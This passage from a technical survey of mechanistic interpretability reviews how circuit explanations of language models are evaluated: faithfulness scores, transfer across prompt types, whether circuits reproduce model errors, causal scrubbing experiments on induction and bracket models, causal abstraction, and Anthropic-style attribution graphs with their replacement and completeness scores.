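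Miller, Chughtai and Saunders had reported the same sensitivity in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024). They also found that a circuit can match the model on average but be far off on individual prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) that the most extreme mismatches come from how the recovered fraction is calculated. Their main example is a grammar task in which GPT-2 small has to favor a singular verb after "The book on the table". On one sentence, the recovered fraction differed from 1 by about 0.27 with a circuit of 31 connections but by about 80 with a larger circuit.

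The denominator of the recovered fraction is the change in the model's own output between the original and the altered prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the extreme values came from sentences where this change was close to zero. On those sentences, the gap between circuit and model tended to be small before the division. A very bad score on a single prompt may therefore mean only that the model had almost no preference between answers for the circuit to reproduce.

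### Circuits from one kind of sentence tested on another

Circuit differences between kinds of sentence are harder to dismiss. Wu and colleagues also searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences in the grammar task. The sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common, though circuits within each group overlapped heavily. They also found that circuits varied by template in the indirect-object and greater-than tasks. The researchers doubt that anyone can find one comprehensive circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in endless ways.

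A lack of shared connections is weak evidence by itself, because different connections can do equivalent work, as Makou and colleagues found for copying. A better test is whether a circuit from one kind of prompt still works on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran this test on four tasks in three models, including GPT-2 small. They wrote 32 variants of the tasks, changing the sentence structure (active or passive, for instance), the number of people or items, or the type of word (names or single letters). For each variant, they found a circuit made of the top 5% of the model's connections. They paired variants and tested each variant's circuit on the other's prompts. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit did worse than the one built for those prompts by more than sampling noise could explain.

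Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, no pairs transferred in both directions, 6 transferred in only one, and 1 in neither. One-way transfers are ambiguous, because one circuit may contain the other plus extra parts. That would fit Nainani and colleagues' finding that when both names repeat, the circuit has all the original heads plus some new connections. The 7 pairs that transferred in neither direction are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms, but they are a small minority. In the simplest task, continuing a repeated sequence, all nine pairs transferred in both directions.

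A circuit can score high on faithfulness across varied prompts even if the model uses more than one mechanism to handle them. Rai and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two unrelated tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. When they ran the same circuit search on an even mixture of the two tasks, they found one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as the specialized circuits. Only 28% of its connections were in both specialized circuits, and nearly all the rest were in one or the other. A circuit built from 15 sentence templates could be a similar combination, and its faithfulness score would not show this.

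### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Researchers use faithfulness to choose between circuits as well as to grade them. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team that retested the 26 heads, examines whether the faithfulness score picks the better of two circuits of equal size. The team scored each circuit on 100 prompts by the KL divergence between its output and the model's. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model (or, for greater-than, a valid later year). They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the second measure.

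The researchers compared circuits from four automated search methods on four tasks in pretrained models. With resample ablation throughout, faithfulness misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of circuit pairs, depending on the method. The resulting losses were usually small, averaging one or two percentage points. Errors could be far worse with zero ablation. Among edited versions of the published greater-than circuit, 53% of pairs were misranked, and the circuit ranked higher did worse by an average of 26 points.

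Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. The heads in a circuit normally receive input from the rest of the model. Once researchers ablate the rest, these heads receive inputs that the intact model would never give them on that prompt. A circuit may then score well because it works despite these inputs, even if it is a worse account of the intact model.

To test this, the researchers took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the model's own signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases they found a set of signals that made the score favor the other circuit, both on the original prompts and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the places where a part receives outside input was enough. The rankings therefore depend on what replaces the rest of the model. But the researchers chose these pairs because they were clearly misranked, and tried up to 50 restorations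 on each. They also used resample ablation to decide which circuit was better, so that judgment may be distorted too.

### The errors that the circuit doesn't make

GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name on fewer than 1% of the original kind of prompt. The procedure "drop the repeated name and output the other one" never makes this mistake, so it would match the model's answer on about 99% of prompts but reproduce none of its errors. Its average score would be almost the same as that of a circuit that captures what the model does.

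For this reason, Zhang and colleagues measured agreement separately for right and wrong answers in a September 2026 study. They ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 prompts and counted only the two names as possible answers. The model chose the wrong name on 884 prompts. They tested circuits on all these errors and on 10,000 prompts that the model got right. A circuit agrees with the model on an error only if it also chooses the wrong name.

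The table gives the results with mean ablation. Besides the 26 heads and Edge Pruning, it includes ACDC, which tries deleting one connection at a time, and EAP-IG, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients. The last two columns come from a control for close calls, explained below.

| Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong | Right, close calls matched | Wrong, close calls matched |
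|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 heads of Wang and colleagues | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.1% | 11.3% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.0% | 11.1% |

The 26 heads gave the right answer on about 85% of the prompts that the model got wrong. The automated methods had the same problem, even though they were designed to match the model's full output and did not specifically reward right answers. EAP-IG did best, but it needed 6,498 connections and still failed to reproduce more than half of the model's errors.

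The 26 heads agree with the model less often on its errors than on its right answers, and the closeness of the model's choices explains little of this gap. Closeness could matter because, if errors tend to be close calls, a small inaccuracy in the circuit could tip the choice to the other name. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a right answer that the model had preferred by nearly the same margin, to within 0.1 logits, and found partners for 805 of the 884 errors. In these pairs, the 26 heads still agreed with 94.9% of the right answers but only 14.8% of the errors. Closeness explains about a third of the gap for EAP-IG, whose agreement on right answers fell to 81.9%.

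Results on other tasks were mixed. In a small model that fills in Python documentation, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its right answers, so circuits don't always reproduce right answers better than errors. On multiple-choice science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, one circuit agreed with the model on 80.0% of its right answers and 54.9% of its errors. When right answers and errors were matched for how close the model's choice was, agreement on right answers fell to 46.7% and their advantage over errors disappeared.

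Including more errors in the search data helped only partly. When the researchers ran ACDC on equal numbers of errors and right answers, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 44.2% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.4% on right answers. Other fixes worked no better than raising the repeated name's score on every prompt, which produces more wrong answers but doesn't explain why the model makes a mistake on one sentence and not another.

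### Two computations that were missing

Zhang and colleagues then searched for what the 26 heads lacked. They considered 3,574 candidates, each a single head at a single position, such as head 0.3 at "Mary". The search favored additions that reproduced more of the model's errors. It penalized extra pairs and any loss of agreement with the model on right answers beyond half a percentage point. It selected 63 additions, which expanded the circuit from 26 head-position pairs to 89.

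On 26,000 new prompts with 225 errors, the additions raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%. (The 15.2% in the table comes from a different set of prompts.) Agreement on right answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. Random additions of the same size and structure brought agreement on errors to between 17% and 41%. Raising the repeated name's score on every prompt, by enough to lose as many right answers, brought it to only 20%. With resample ablation, the additions also raised agreement on errors, from 41% to 61%. In a later check on 5,200 prompts, agreement on right answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the researchers had meant to allow.

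In total, the larger circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed. Zhang and colleagues traced them to two computations.

One involves the object being given. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the right answer is "Sara", but GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to "Courtney". Some of the added heads carry information from the word "bone". This changes how the S-inhibition heads read the signal that Courtney is the repeated name, so they no longer steer the name movers away from her. When the researchers copied the changed S-inhibition signal into the original circuit, the circuit made the same mistake as the model on 120 of the 137 prompts.

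They also replaced the information from the object with information from the word "snack", leaving the rest of the sentence alone, and this restored the right answer on 107 prompts. When they repeated the swap but held the output of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore affects the answer largely through the S-inhibition heads. The researchers don't know why a word like "bone" causes these errors.

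The other computation takes place at the right name, where five heads in the first layer and later MLPs change the vector that represents the name. The name movers then attend to it less and the negative name movers attend to it more, and both effects make the right answer less likely. Copying the changed keys for that name into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Changing the keys at other positions reproduced none. Wang and colleagues had not investigated this route because they traced only the name movers' queries.

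Even the larger circuit misses a quarter of the errors, and the additions that tripled its size explain mistakes on fewer than 1% of prompts. Zhang and colleagues examined only one circuit in detail and don't claim that the same computations cause errors elsewhere. They consider reproducing errors a necessary test of an explanation but not a sufficient one, because a circuit could give the same wrong answers as the model for different reasons. The test also requires a task on which the model makes errors, so they left out greater-than, where the model's top choice is always right.

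### A circuit of 189 heads

Additions on this scale raise the question of how large a circuit can get and still explain anything. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, November 2026) offers a good test. It studies how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In a typical prompt, the label "bar" follows each complaint and "foo" follows each compliment, and the model has to label a new sentence. The labels are arbitrary, so the model can only learn them from the prompt. The paper focuses on Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads and about 30 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small.

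In their account, the model works in these steps:

1. At each label, about 20 "writer" heads add information about what kind of sentence came before it.
2. At the end of the prompt, two heads write what kind of sentence the new one is.
3. About 90 "reader" heads attend to the labels that followed the same kind of sentence, and copy them.
4. Later heads and MLPs help turn the result into logits.
5. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the score of the most recent label, much as negative name movers do with names.

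Another signal indicates whether any label has occurred twice. Without it, the readers mostly attend to the start of the prompt and copy nothing useful.

Gao and Gao measured success by the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other one. They kept 79 heads and the late MLPs, and ablated all other heads only at the last position of the prompt. They summarize the result as preserving about 60% of the margin, though their detailed figures work out to between 49% and 77%, depending on the type of label and the ablation. Everything before the last position ran normally, including the writers, so the score measures how the model reads the labels and not how it stores the information there.

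This score also depended heavily on the ablation method. When the replacement values were averages over ordinary text, the circuit did no better than a random set of heads. An early version of the resampling test took replacement values from the same examples with a different pair of invented labels, which gave the circuit helpful information. With one type of label, this mistake put the circuit's margin 0.49 above the intact model's. After Gao and Gao corrected it, the circuit's margin was 0.28 below the intact model's.

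They found another 110 heads by testing prompts whose labels were real words, such as "animal" and "food". On those prompts, the resulting circuit of 189 heads no longer fell measurably short of the intact model. The part of the margin that follows the examples, as opposed to the meanings of the words, was 2.87 in the intact model and 0.16 lower in the circuit, a difference within the margin of error. On the invented labels, however, the circuit's margins were about 2.6 and 2.1 times the intact model's, further off than with 79 heads. Most of the late heads outside the circuit lower the model's confidence, so leaving them out makes it too confident.

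Gao and Gao call the circuit complete for the layers that read the labels because removing the other heads in those layers no longer lowers the margin. This is a weaker standard than matching the model. The claim also doesn't cover the early layers, where they found hundreds of heads with tiny effects and no distinct parts to name.

The number of heads is not in itself a reason to reject the explanation. The circuit contains 16% of the heads in Qwen3-4B, a slightly smaller share than the 26 heads make up in GPT-2 small (18%). Gao and Gao explain that the circuit needs many heads because no single head directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so an answer with a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven. Removing any one reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09, but removing 20 together lowered it by 0.74. Their explanation therefore describes groups of heads with a common role, and it is short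 if each description holds for the whole group.

They tested one such description by writing down how much attention a reader should pay to the matching labels. If n of the N labels in the prompt match, the formula amounts to:

share of attention = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + c)

L is how much more strongly the head attends to a matching label than to one that doesn't match, and c stands for attention to everything else in the prompt. Gao and Gao fitted these two numbers for each head on prompts with twelve examples. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads. With the same numbers, it predicted attention on prompts with one example of each kind with a median error of 0.07. It failed on prompts with eighteen examples, where the median error was 0.15 and the prediction was nearly always too high. Two numbers per head are therefore enough to describe most of the readers,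 but only on shorter prompts.

The score for the 189 heads is evidence for the list of heads, not for descriptions like this one. During that test, every head in the circuit did whatever it normally does, including anything its description leaves out or gets wrong, so the score would have been the same if Gao and Gao had misdescribed every group. The same is true of the 87% for the 26 heads in GPT-2 small.

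## Causal scrubbing: testing what each part is said to mean

Someone can find all the important parts of a circuit without understanding what each one does, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge in *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, a companion piece to their paper. A claim such as "the S-inhibition heads pass on which name to avoid" therefore needs its own test.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a way to test claims about what each part of a model represents. Suppose the claim is that an attention head passes on only whether a name is repeated. Then, on a prompt with a repeated name, replacing the head's output with its output from any other such prompt should leave the model's performance unchanged. If performance drops, the claim is wrong or incomplete.

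### A hypothesis as two graphs and a mapping

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, define a hypothesis as a combination of three things:

- A graph of the model, in which each node is a computation (such as a head) and the arrows show which results feed into which.
- An interpretation graph, a simpler graph whose nodes usually compute something a person can understand, such as whether a number is greater than 3.
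- A mapping that matches each node of the interpretation graph to a node of the model.

If the mapping leaves out part of the model, the hypothesis is that this part doesn't matter for the behavior. Researchers may also redraw the model's graph, as long as the new graph computes the same output for every input. For instance, they can split a head's output into a formula's prediction and an error term, then claim that only the prediction matters.

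The mapping implies only that two inputs are interchangeable at a model node if they give the same answer at the matching interpretation node. It doesn't specify how the model encodes "greater than 3". The implied claim is weaker than a full claim about meaning, but researchers can test it without knowing the encoding.

Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a small model that reads three numbers and outputs true or false. Parts A, B and C read the numbers, and part D combines their results. According to the hypothesis, A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, D checks whether at least one passed, and C and the third number don't matter.

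### The swaps, step by step

Causal scrubbing works backward from the output. In this example, the first two inputs come from Chan and colleagues and the others are invented:

1. Pick a reference input, (5, 6, 7), whose correct label is "true". This label will be used to score the final answer.
2. The interpretation of D gives "true" for (5, 6, 7). Pick a random input that also gives "true" at D, such as (8, 0, 4).
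3. For (8, 0, 4), the interpretation of A gives "yes", because 8 is greater than 3. Pick a random input that also gives "yes" at A, such as (9, 1, 2).
4. For (8, 0, 4), the interpretation of B gives "no", because 0 is not greater than 3. Pick a random input that also gives "no" at B, such as (1, 2, 8).
5. A should use only the first number, so keep the 9 and take the other two numbers from a random input. A might then run on (9, 3, 6). In the same way, keep the 2 for B, which might run on (7, 2, 1).
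6. C should not matter, so run it on any random input, such as (2, 7, 5).
7. Feed these outputs of A, B and C into D, and score the answer against the label "true".

By the end, only the reference input's label remains. Even the answer at B has changed from "yes" to "no". If the hypothesis is right, D should still give "true", because only one check needs to pass. Researchers repeat the process many times with new random choices and compare the average loss with the model's normal loss.

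The method makes every kind of swap that the hypothesis allows, all in the same run. If one part feeds into two later parts, it runs separately for each of them, usually on different inputs. This makes the test strict, but it takes a lot of computation because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation graph.

All the swaps are resample ablations. Chan and colleagues prefer these because they want to test whether a part's output carries relevant information, not whether the model could do without the part. They give the example of a model that normally relies on one module but has learned to use a backup when that module is switched off. Mean ablation could trigger the backup and make the first module look irrelevant. An output taken from another input is still normal for that module, so the model uses the misleading information and does worse.

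The usual score, loss recovered, is the recovered fraction measured with loss. Researchers usually set the baseline by shuffling the model's answers among the inputs. *Causal scrubbing* warns in its appendix that the percentage is useful for comparing hypotheses but not very meaningful as a fraction.

### Induction in a two-layer model

Redwood Research tested the standard account of induction heads on a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. When a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", the model should predict "ley", the last of the name's three tokens ("D", "urs" and "ley"). In the standard account, a previous-token head in the first layer marks the first "ley" as coming after "urs". At the second "urs", an induction head in the second layer finds that mark and copies "ley".

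*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports an experiment on ordinary web text that measured the loss only after tokens where induction tends to help. The model's loss there was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the researchers gave its two induction heads a different text. The hypotheses had to account for this difference of 0.053, and the percentages below are shares of it.

The standard account implies that the induction heads' values come directly from the token they attend to, their queries come directly from the current token, and their keys come from the previous-token head. Tested separately, the claims about values, queries and keys recovered 90%, 51% and 79% of the loss. Tested together, they recovered only 35%. Some researchers who had earlier published a paper on induction heads had guessed roughly that figure.

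The team then refined the hypothesis five times:

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add the other first-layer heads, using their typical attention to nearby tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
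| 4. Return to version 2, but use a simple rule for three of those heads in the queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. Add a rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first refinement accounts for the many first-layer heads that attend partly to the current token, which changes that token's vector predictably. The second allows for matches longer than one token. If both "D" and "urs" have occurred before in that order, "ley" is a safer prediction than if only "urs" has.

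The third refinement recovered the most, but it was less specific because it let four heads behave as they normally do. Three of these heads often attend to earlier copies of the current token. In the first layer, attending to a copy has the same effect as attending to the token itself. For the fourth refinement, the researchers therefore treated these heads as if they always attended to the current token, and swapped only the error in that approximation. This more informative hypothesis recovered 86%.

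The last refinement concerns the previous-token head, which doesn't always attend to the previous token. It behaves differently after "a", "an" and some quotation marks, for example. The researchers used a short list of such cases to sort positions into typical and atypical, and allowed swaps only within each group. They described the rule as clearly somewhat wrong, but it raised the score to 89%.

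These results mostly concern where information flows. Except in the last refinement, the nodes of the interpretation graph had no human-understandable meaning, and the hypothesis specified only which connections mattered. The 86% figure is therefore better evidence of which paths matter than of what information they carry.

### Brackets, and the cost of being specific

Redwood Research's other experiment did test what each part was said to mean. A three-layer transformer with two heads per layer had learned to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". It was 99.99% accurate on random strings, 26% of which were balanced.

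A string is balanced if it passes two checks. It must have as many opening brackets as closing ones, and the opening brackets must never outnumber the closing ones when the string is read from the right. The researchers first claimed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the result of the first check and head 2.1 carries the result of the second. To test this, they replaced each head's output with its output on a random string that had the same result on the relevant check. This recovered 88% of the loss. When they added that heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check whether the string begins with an opening bracket, the figure rose to 93%.

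They then added claims about how the heads get this information:

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% |
| Three heads carry the results of the checks | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, plus how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their result | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The same as the 93% version, plus how head 2.1 gets its result | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
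| All of these claims | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The added claim about heads 1.0 and 2.0 is that they rely on head 0.0, whose output at the first bracket encodes the proportion of opening brackets in the string. The added claim about head 2.1 is that it receives a separate pass-or-fail result from every position.

The claim about head 2.1 is especially hard to satisfy because the test can use a different string for each of up to 40 positions, and a false sign of imbalance at any one of them can make the model answer "unbalanced". The first version recovered 77%. The researchers then took into account that head 0.0 attends somewhat to earlier brackets as well as later ones, which raised the figure to 84%.

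The scores fell because a more specific hypothesis allows more swaps, so any errors in it do more damage. The 93% hypothesis is more accurate than the 72% one, but it explains less of the computation. Even a fairly high score can be weak evidence for a particular claim. When the researchers replaced the output of head 0.0 on the paths to heads 1.0 and 2.0 with its output on a random string, the model still recovered 84%, compared with 88% when they made only the swaps allowed by the claim about that head.

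### A score of 72% with a loss worse than guessing

The 72% hypothesis had a loss of 1.22. A program that ignores the string and always gives a 26% chance that it is balanced does much better:

loss = −(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) = 0.573

Both figures are correct. The baseline for loss recovered was the model's own answers shuffled among the strings, not this constant guess. The shuffled answers are right 61% of the time, but the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer for each string, so the wrong ones raise the average loss to 4.30. The hypothesis therefore scores (4.30 − 1.22) / (4.30 − 0.0003), or 72%. By the same formula, the constant guess would score 87%. If the constant guess were the baseline, the hypothesis would score about −113%.

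The accuracy figures help explain how a hypothesis can be informative despite such a high loss. The scrubbed model classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for calling every string unbalanced, so it kept some information about which strings were balanced. But it was also very confident when it was wrong. If its correct answers added nothing to the loss, an average loss of 1.22 with 18% of answers wrong would mean a loss of about 6.8 per mistake, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of around 0.1%.

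The researchers defended the result on similar grounds. The swaps preserve the normal variation in the model's internal values, so the scrubbed model can be as confident as the original even when the swaps have misled it. They expected that just rescaling its confidence would make it much better than the constant guess, but did not report testing this. They also agreed that they should have included the comparison with the constant guess in the original write-up. A critic replied that numbers worse than a constant guess need extensive justification before anyone else should care about them. The 82% accuracy is some justification, but it is only eight percentage points higher than the accuracy of always answering "unbalanced".

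### Wrong hypotheses that can pass

A hypothesis can get a perfect score by being vague. If the interpretation graph has a single node, "is the string balanced?", mapped to the whole model, the test can swap the model's answer only for its answer on another string with the same label. The loss doesn't change, but the hypothesis explains nothing about how the model works. More generally, causal scrubbing can't distinguish two methods inside one node if they always give the same result. For positive numbers, the hypothesis that a part checks whether x is greater than y will pass even if the part checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y.

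The test can tell methods apart once the hypothesis breaks them into steps. In a later evaluation, researchers built an artificial model that added four digits in a fixed order, then tested all 24 possible orders as hypotheses. The correct order had no error, and neither did the order that only swapped the first two digits, since their sum is the same. The error grew as the hypothesis got more of the intermediate sums wrong. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing how much the hypothesis specifies, which loss recovered doesn't measure.

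Another problem is that errors can cancel out in an average. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a game in which a model has to guess one bit of a scrambled number. In easy rounds, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model can't do better than chance, so it guesses in easy rounds and answers "I don't know" in hard ones, which scores 0. If the two kinds of round are equally common, it averages 0.25 points per round.

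Suppose someone claims that the model gives the correct answer in hard rounds. Causal scrubbing then replaces a hard input with another input that has the same claimed answer. Half the time, the replacement is an easy input on which the model happens to guess that answer, so the scrubbed model earns 10 points. Its average over all rounds is about 2.6 points, ten times the real figure, because the false hypothesis allows scrubbing to swap in inputs that produce the right answers. In a larger hypothesis, a gain like this could hide a loss caused by a mistake elsewhere.

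One remedy is to compare the scrubbed and original outputs on each input instead of comparing averages. The Redwood researchers were reluctant to do this because an explanation would then have to reproduce random noise in the model's behavior, including noise that doesn't affect its average performance. An explanation could also match every output and still be incomplete. If two parts of a model each add the same amount and a third subtracts it, an explanation that omits the third part and one of the first two will match the output perfectly.

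They proposed an adversary instead, someone who tries to change the score by adding details to the hypothesis or choosing which of the allowed swaps to make. In the bracket experiment, the researchers split the signal at each position into several pieces and swapped them separately. The recovered loss rose from 77% to 84%, even though the hypothesis had become more specific. They concluded that the improvement was not legitimate, because mixing pieces from different strings had diluted the false signs of imbalance. An adversary could have required all the pieces to come from the same string, which would have brought the score back to 77%. But the researchers had no general solution for cases where the adversary and the original hypothesis divide up the model in incompatible ways.

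The results also depend on the data. If no other input has the property that matters under the hypothesis, there is nothing to swap in. If two properties usually occur together, the test may not show which one the model uses. In the bracket experiment, the incomplete version of the first check scored 88%, with no obvious sign that anything was missing. The researchers found the improvement because they already suspected it from other evidence.

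Chan and colleagues treat this dependence as part of the method, because a hypothesis explains behavior on a particular dataset, and the choice of dataset determines which behaviors it must cover. Testing on more varied data is the natural response, but it makes the behavior harder to explain. The induction hypotheses recovered less of the loss when the researchers included all tokens. The bracket experiment left out strings designed to be difficult, on which the model made more mistakes.

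### Swaps that should change the answer

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should be harmless. A reader of the original post suggested also making swaps that should change the model's behavior and checking that they do. The researchers were open to the idea but worried that such swaps could put the model in a state that never normally occurs, so that even a correct hypothesis might fail the test.

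Causal abstraction is a more general theory that includes swaps of this kind. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out when a simple causal model counts as a faithful simplification of a complicated one. The basic test gives a part of the neural network the value it would have on another input, makes the matching change in the simple model, and compares the results. In the example with three numbers, a researcher could run the model on (5, 0, 7) but give A its output from (1, 2, 8). Neither check now passes, so the interpretation and the model should both change their answers from "true" to "false". The share of such swaps on which the two agree gives a graded score. The theory also covers concepts spread across many neurons, and it describes causal scrubbing, activation patching and sparse autoencoders in the same terms. The basic test and causal scrubbing sometimes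 disagree about a hypothesis. The basic test is not always the stricter of the two, because causal scrubbing can run the same part on different inputs for different paths.

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces the use of causal abstraction on neural networks to 2020, when researchers studied how transformers handle negation and relations between word meanings. It also points out that researchers have to think of the right hypothesis before they can test it, a limitation that causal scrubbing shares.

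### The indirect-object circuit under the stricter test

Variengien, who had helped find the circuit for indirect objects, later tested it with causal scrubbing. When paths in the circuit could run through any MLP, the scrubbed model kept 50% of the original logit difference. In a stricter version that allowed only direct connections between heads in the circuit, it kept 22%. The circuit's original faithfulness score was 87%.

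Variengien attributed the gap partly to resample ablation, which does more damage here than mean ablation. The other reason was that causal scrubbing tests paths as well as heads. In the faithfulness test, a name mover could receive correct information from any earlier head in the circuit, even if the explanation included no such connection. Causal scrubbing blocked these extra routes. Results varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points in the first test, but the average over 100 samples should be accurate to within about six points.

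Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than the faithfulness score had suggested, but that the result didn't cast serious doubt on the paper's claims. Many other paths mattered, and there was no concise way to describe them. The experiments replaced inputs only on the paths outside the circuit, so they didn't test the descriptions of what the heads pass on, such as the claim that S-inhibition heads indicate where John was first mentioned.

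Causal scrubbing has no official threshold for accepting an explanation. A few months after publishing it, one of the researchers wrote in a comment that they no longer knew how to interpret the percentages, although they would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored around 95%. Of the results above, only individual parts of the induction hypothesis and the trivial hypothesis about the whole bracket model reach that level. In a later review of the work, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy examples, and that probably nobody would. The negative results helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. Shlegeris recommended judging methods by whether they help with practical tasks instead.

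That review is now old, but none of the language-model explanations described so far, up to the 189-head circuit of November 2026, has passed a full scrub. The researchers who trained models with mostly zero weights to make their circuits easier to read did not fully scrub those circuits either.

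## Attribution graphs and the computation they leave as error

The circuits for indirect objects and greater-than left most of what the MLPs do unexplained. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) start with the MLPs. They break the MLPs' output into features, then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features active on one prompt influence one another and the answer.

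Error nodes in the graph represent any MLP output that the features fail to reproduce, so researchers can measure this part of what the graph leaves unexplained. The graph also doesn't show why attention heads attend where they do or whether the features reach the answer by the same steps as the model, and neither gap appears as error.

### Building a graph for one prompt

An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP layer. A cross-layer transcoder covers all the layers at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, and can add to the reconstructed MLP output at that layer and every later one:

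features at layer k = JumpReLU(encoder for k × residual stream at k)

reconstructed MLP output at layer m = sum over all k ≤ m of (decoder from k to m × features at k)

JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training rewards a close match to the real MLP outputs and penalizes active features, so only a few are active on any token.

Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter, because models often strengthen the same signal in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder represented the whole chain with features in layer 1.

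Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku. Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder's reconstructions gives a replacement model, which can run on its own. The best replacement for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, since it included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

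A replacement that disagrees with the model half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Save its attention patterns, its MLP outputs and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream before each layer.
2. Substitute the transcoder's features for the MLPs.
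3. Freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their saved values.
4. At each layer and position, add the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction. This difference is an error node.

The local replacement now gives exactly the original output. That is no evidence for the explanation, because step 4 guarantees it.

Freezing makes the influence of one feature on another linear. The value of an edge is the source's activation times a weight, which is the sum of the contributions of every path from source to target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A feature's input before the threshold is the sum of its incoming edges. Edges can start at prompt tokens, active features or error nodes, and end at features or likely next tokens. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops there.

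Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The researchers prune it by keeping the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the most important edges between them. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes. On one prompt about an acronym, pruning from 236 nodes to 55 lowered the completeness score, defined below, from 0.87 to 0.70. The researchers also group features with similar roles by hand.

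### The replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of the influence in a graph comes from features and tokens, and how much from errors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives exact formulas for both. Each formula first takes the absolute value of every edge weight, then divides the weights of each node's incoming edges by their total so that they sum to 1. A node's influence on the answer is the sum over all paths from the node to the answer, where each path counts as the product of its edge weights.

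replacement score = total influence of the prompt tokens on the answer

completeness score = sum of (influence of a node × share of its input that doesn't come from error nodes) / sum of the influences

The sums in the completeness score run over all the features and the answer itself, which has an influence of 1. Here is an invented graph with one token, one error node, one feature and one answer:

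| Edge | Weight | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| Token to feature | 3 | 0.75 |
| Error to feature | 1 | 0.25 |
| Feature to answer | 6 | 0.6 |
| Token to answer | 2 | 0.2 |
| Error to answer | −2 | 0.2 |

The token influences the answer directly and through the feature:

replacement score = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65

The answer gets 0.8 of its input from sources other than the error node, and the feature gets 0.75:

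completeness score = (1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.6) = 0.78

Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it counts only the error in each node's direct inputs. In the calculation for the answer, the feature counts as a fully explained input, even though a quarter of the feature's own input is error. In the replacement score, errors compound along each path. If every node got 20% of its input from errors, a two-step path would keep 64% of its influence and a four-step path 41%.

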